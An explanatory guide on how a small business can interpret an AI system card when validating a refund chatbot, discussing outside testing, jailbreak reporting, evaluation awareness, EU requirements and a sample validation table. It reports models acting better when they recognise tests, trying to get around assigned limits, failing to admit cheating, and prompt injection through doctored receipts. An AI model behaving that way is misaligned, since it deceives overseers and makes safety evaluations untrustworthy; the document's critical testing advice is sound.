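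METR did this work under an unpaid agreement. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR states that it did not assess the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) or check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. This reporting is close to the practices in the NIST draft because a reader can see the work's purpose, the access METR had and the limits. However, the work was not red teaming and is not relevant to refunds.

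The card's executive summary is easier to misread. It says external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination", referring to the determination that the model remains far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. A hurried buyer could take the sentence as an endorsement of the model's general safety.

Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's restrictions) against its cyber safeguards. This result means little without the number of testers, the hours they spent and the definition of "critical". Anthropic has also set the safeguards more strictly than usual while it works to reduce false alarms, so some legitimate security work will probably trigger them.

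Anyone can attack the released model, but Anthropic's service redirects most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, an older model. An outsider who tried to repeat the card's cyber tests through an ordinary account would therefore mostly be testing Opus 4.8, so the test record should state which model gave each answer.

### When a model recognises a test

The card rates overall alignment risk as low, based on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). That report, from August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) "may be more prevalent than we believe". A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in evaluations than it is.

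Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the tasks it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Rule-breaking in tests | Rule-breaking in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 85% | 0.3% | 2% |

This also affects comparisons between models. Help Net Security reports that, in one test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. As the table shows, a rise in recognition from none to 85% would produce the same drop without any change in how the model behaves in real use. That is an extreme case, and better training probably explains much of the improvement, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much. Without a baseline, an 85% reduction could also mean a fall from 20 attempts in 1,000 runs to three, or from 200 to 30.

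Anthropic says that every attempt was low in severity and that the model reported each one itself. A reader should ask how Anthropic searched for attempts the model did not report, since models in AISI's tests often failed to admit cheating.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". The International Network advises them to report any such remarks with the results, but adds that a model may recognise a test without saying so. A larger test does not solve this problem. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour used roughly 2,000 scenarios. A sample that large reduces the influence of chance, but if most of the scenarios look artificial, the result is still too favourable.

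More realistic scenarios may help. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says its alignment testing "still has limits". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay about an earlier card, argues that the card was in places more reassuring than its evidence justified. Its reasons include evaluation awareness, the use of similar models as judges, and doubts about whether the behavioural measures capture what they are meant to. The essay does not claim that Opus 4.8 was unsafe.

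The shoe shop has an advantage over Anthropic here because it can check a random sample of real refunds. If the chatbot made errors in 0.5% of test refunds and 2% of live ones, the shop would know its tests were too favourable. The chatbot might have recognised that it was being tested, or the test requests might just have been too easy.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. Their technical documentation must include test results, and the EU's AI Office can request it. Companies that build the models into their own systems are entitled to information about the models'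 capabilities and limitations.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, also sets standards for the tests. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results carry over to real conditions, so models recognizing tests is a problem under the code as well. Providers don't have to publish the full documentation, so a regulator may see much more than the shoe shop can find in a system card.

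### What the shop can take from the card

The card can help the shop choose which models to try and where to test them hardest. The warning about malicious instructions, for example, is a good reason to spend more time testing doctored receipts. Published scores can also help the shop notice if a provider is running the model with the wrong settings. The International Network recommends comparing a small first run with the developer's results and investigating any large discrepancy.

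Anthropic's tests did not include the shop's policy pages, system prompt or payment tool, so the card can't show whether the chatbot applies the 30-day limit or refuses cash for sale shoes. Even where Anthropic tested for the same problem, the shop should not copy Anthropic's figure into its own results. A browser agent that resists instructions hidden in web pages may still follow instructions hidden in a photographed receipt, and the shop's payment tool may stop a refund that the model has wrongly approved.

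### A validation record for the refund chatbot

The record below puts the two kinds of evidence in separate columns. Its fields come from the bank's validation report, and it refers to the red team's finding records for details of individual faults. The supplier's evidence comes from the sources above, and all the shop's entries are invented.

| Item | Supplier's evidence | Shop's evidence and pass mark |
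|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General-purpose model | Answers refund questions; issues refunds of up to $100 without staff approval |
| Version and settings | Opus 5.5; card of 22 September 2026 | Low effort; system prompt 17; policy pages of 1 October; all filters on; tests on 5–9 October |
| Correct answers | None used | 300 past customer questions: 6 wrong (2%; 95% interval 0.7% to 4.3%). Pass mark: upper end below 5% |
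| Robustness | None used | 60 requests in four wordings each: 54 right in all four (90%). Pass mark: 85% |
| Equal treatment | Bias results broadly comparable to Opus 5's | 100 pairs of requests with different customer names: same result in every pair. Pass mark: no differences |
| Prompt injection | Similar to or better than Opus 5, without production safeguards | 300 different doctored receipts: no forbidden refunds, 9 false promises (3%). Pass marks: no refunds; promises below 2% |
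| Actions outside the permitted list | About 85% fewer attempts than Opus 5 | None in 300 runs. Pass mark: none |
| Wrongful refusals | "Rarely" refused harmless requests | 10 of 500 ordinary questions (2%). Pass mark: 3% |
| Outside testers | METR tested AI research ability; not relevant to refunds | Two hired testers for five days; details in the finding records |
| Limits | The model may recognise tests | English only; no live conversations yet |
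| Open finding | None | Too many false promises; the payment system will send all refund confirmations |
| Decision | Suitable for a trial | Staff may use the chatbot; no customer access until it passes a new test for false promises |
| Monitoring | New card for each model version | 200 live refunds checked each week after launch; full retest after any change of model |

Whether the chatbot passes depends on the results in the shop's column. The supplier's prompt injection results look reassuring, but the chatbot missed one of the shop's two pass marks for doctored receipts. "None used" in the supplier's column is acceptable as long as the shop has done its own test. If the shop's column were empty, the correct entry in the record would be "not tested", regardless of the results in the card.

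The manager can also use the record to estimate the remaining risk. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of similar attacks could still succeed. If the shop received 20 doctored receipts a month, that would mean up to about one forbidden refund every five months. The $100 limit keeps that loss small. With a $1,000 limit, the same test result would support a weaker case for launching the chatbot, because each successful attack could cost ten times as much.
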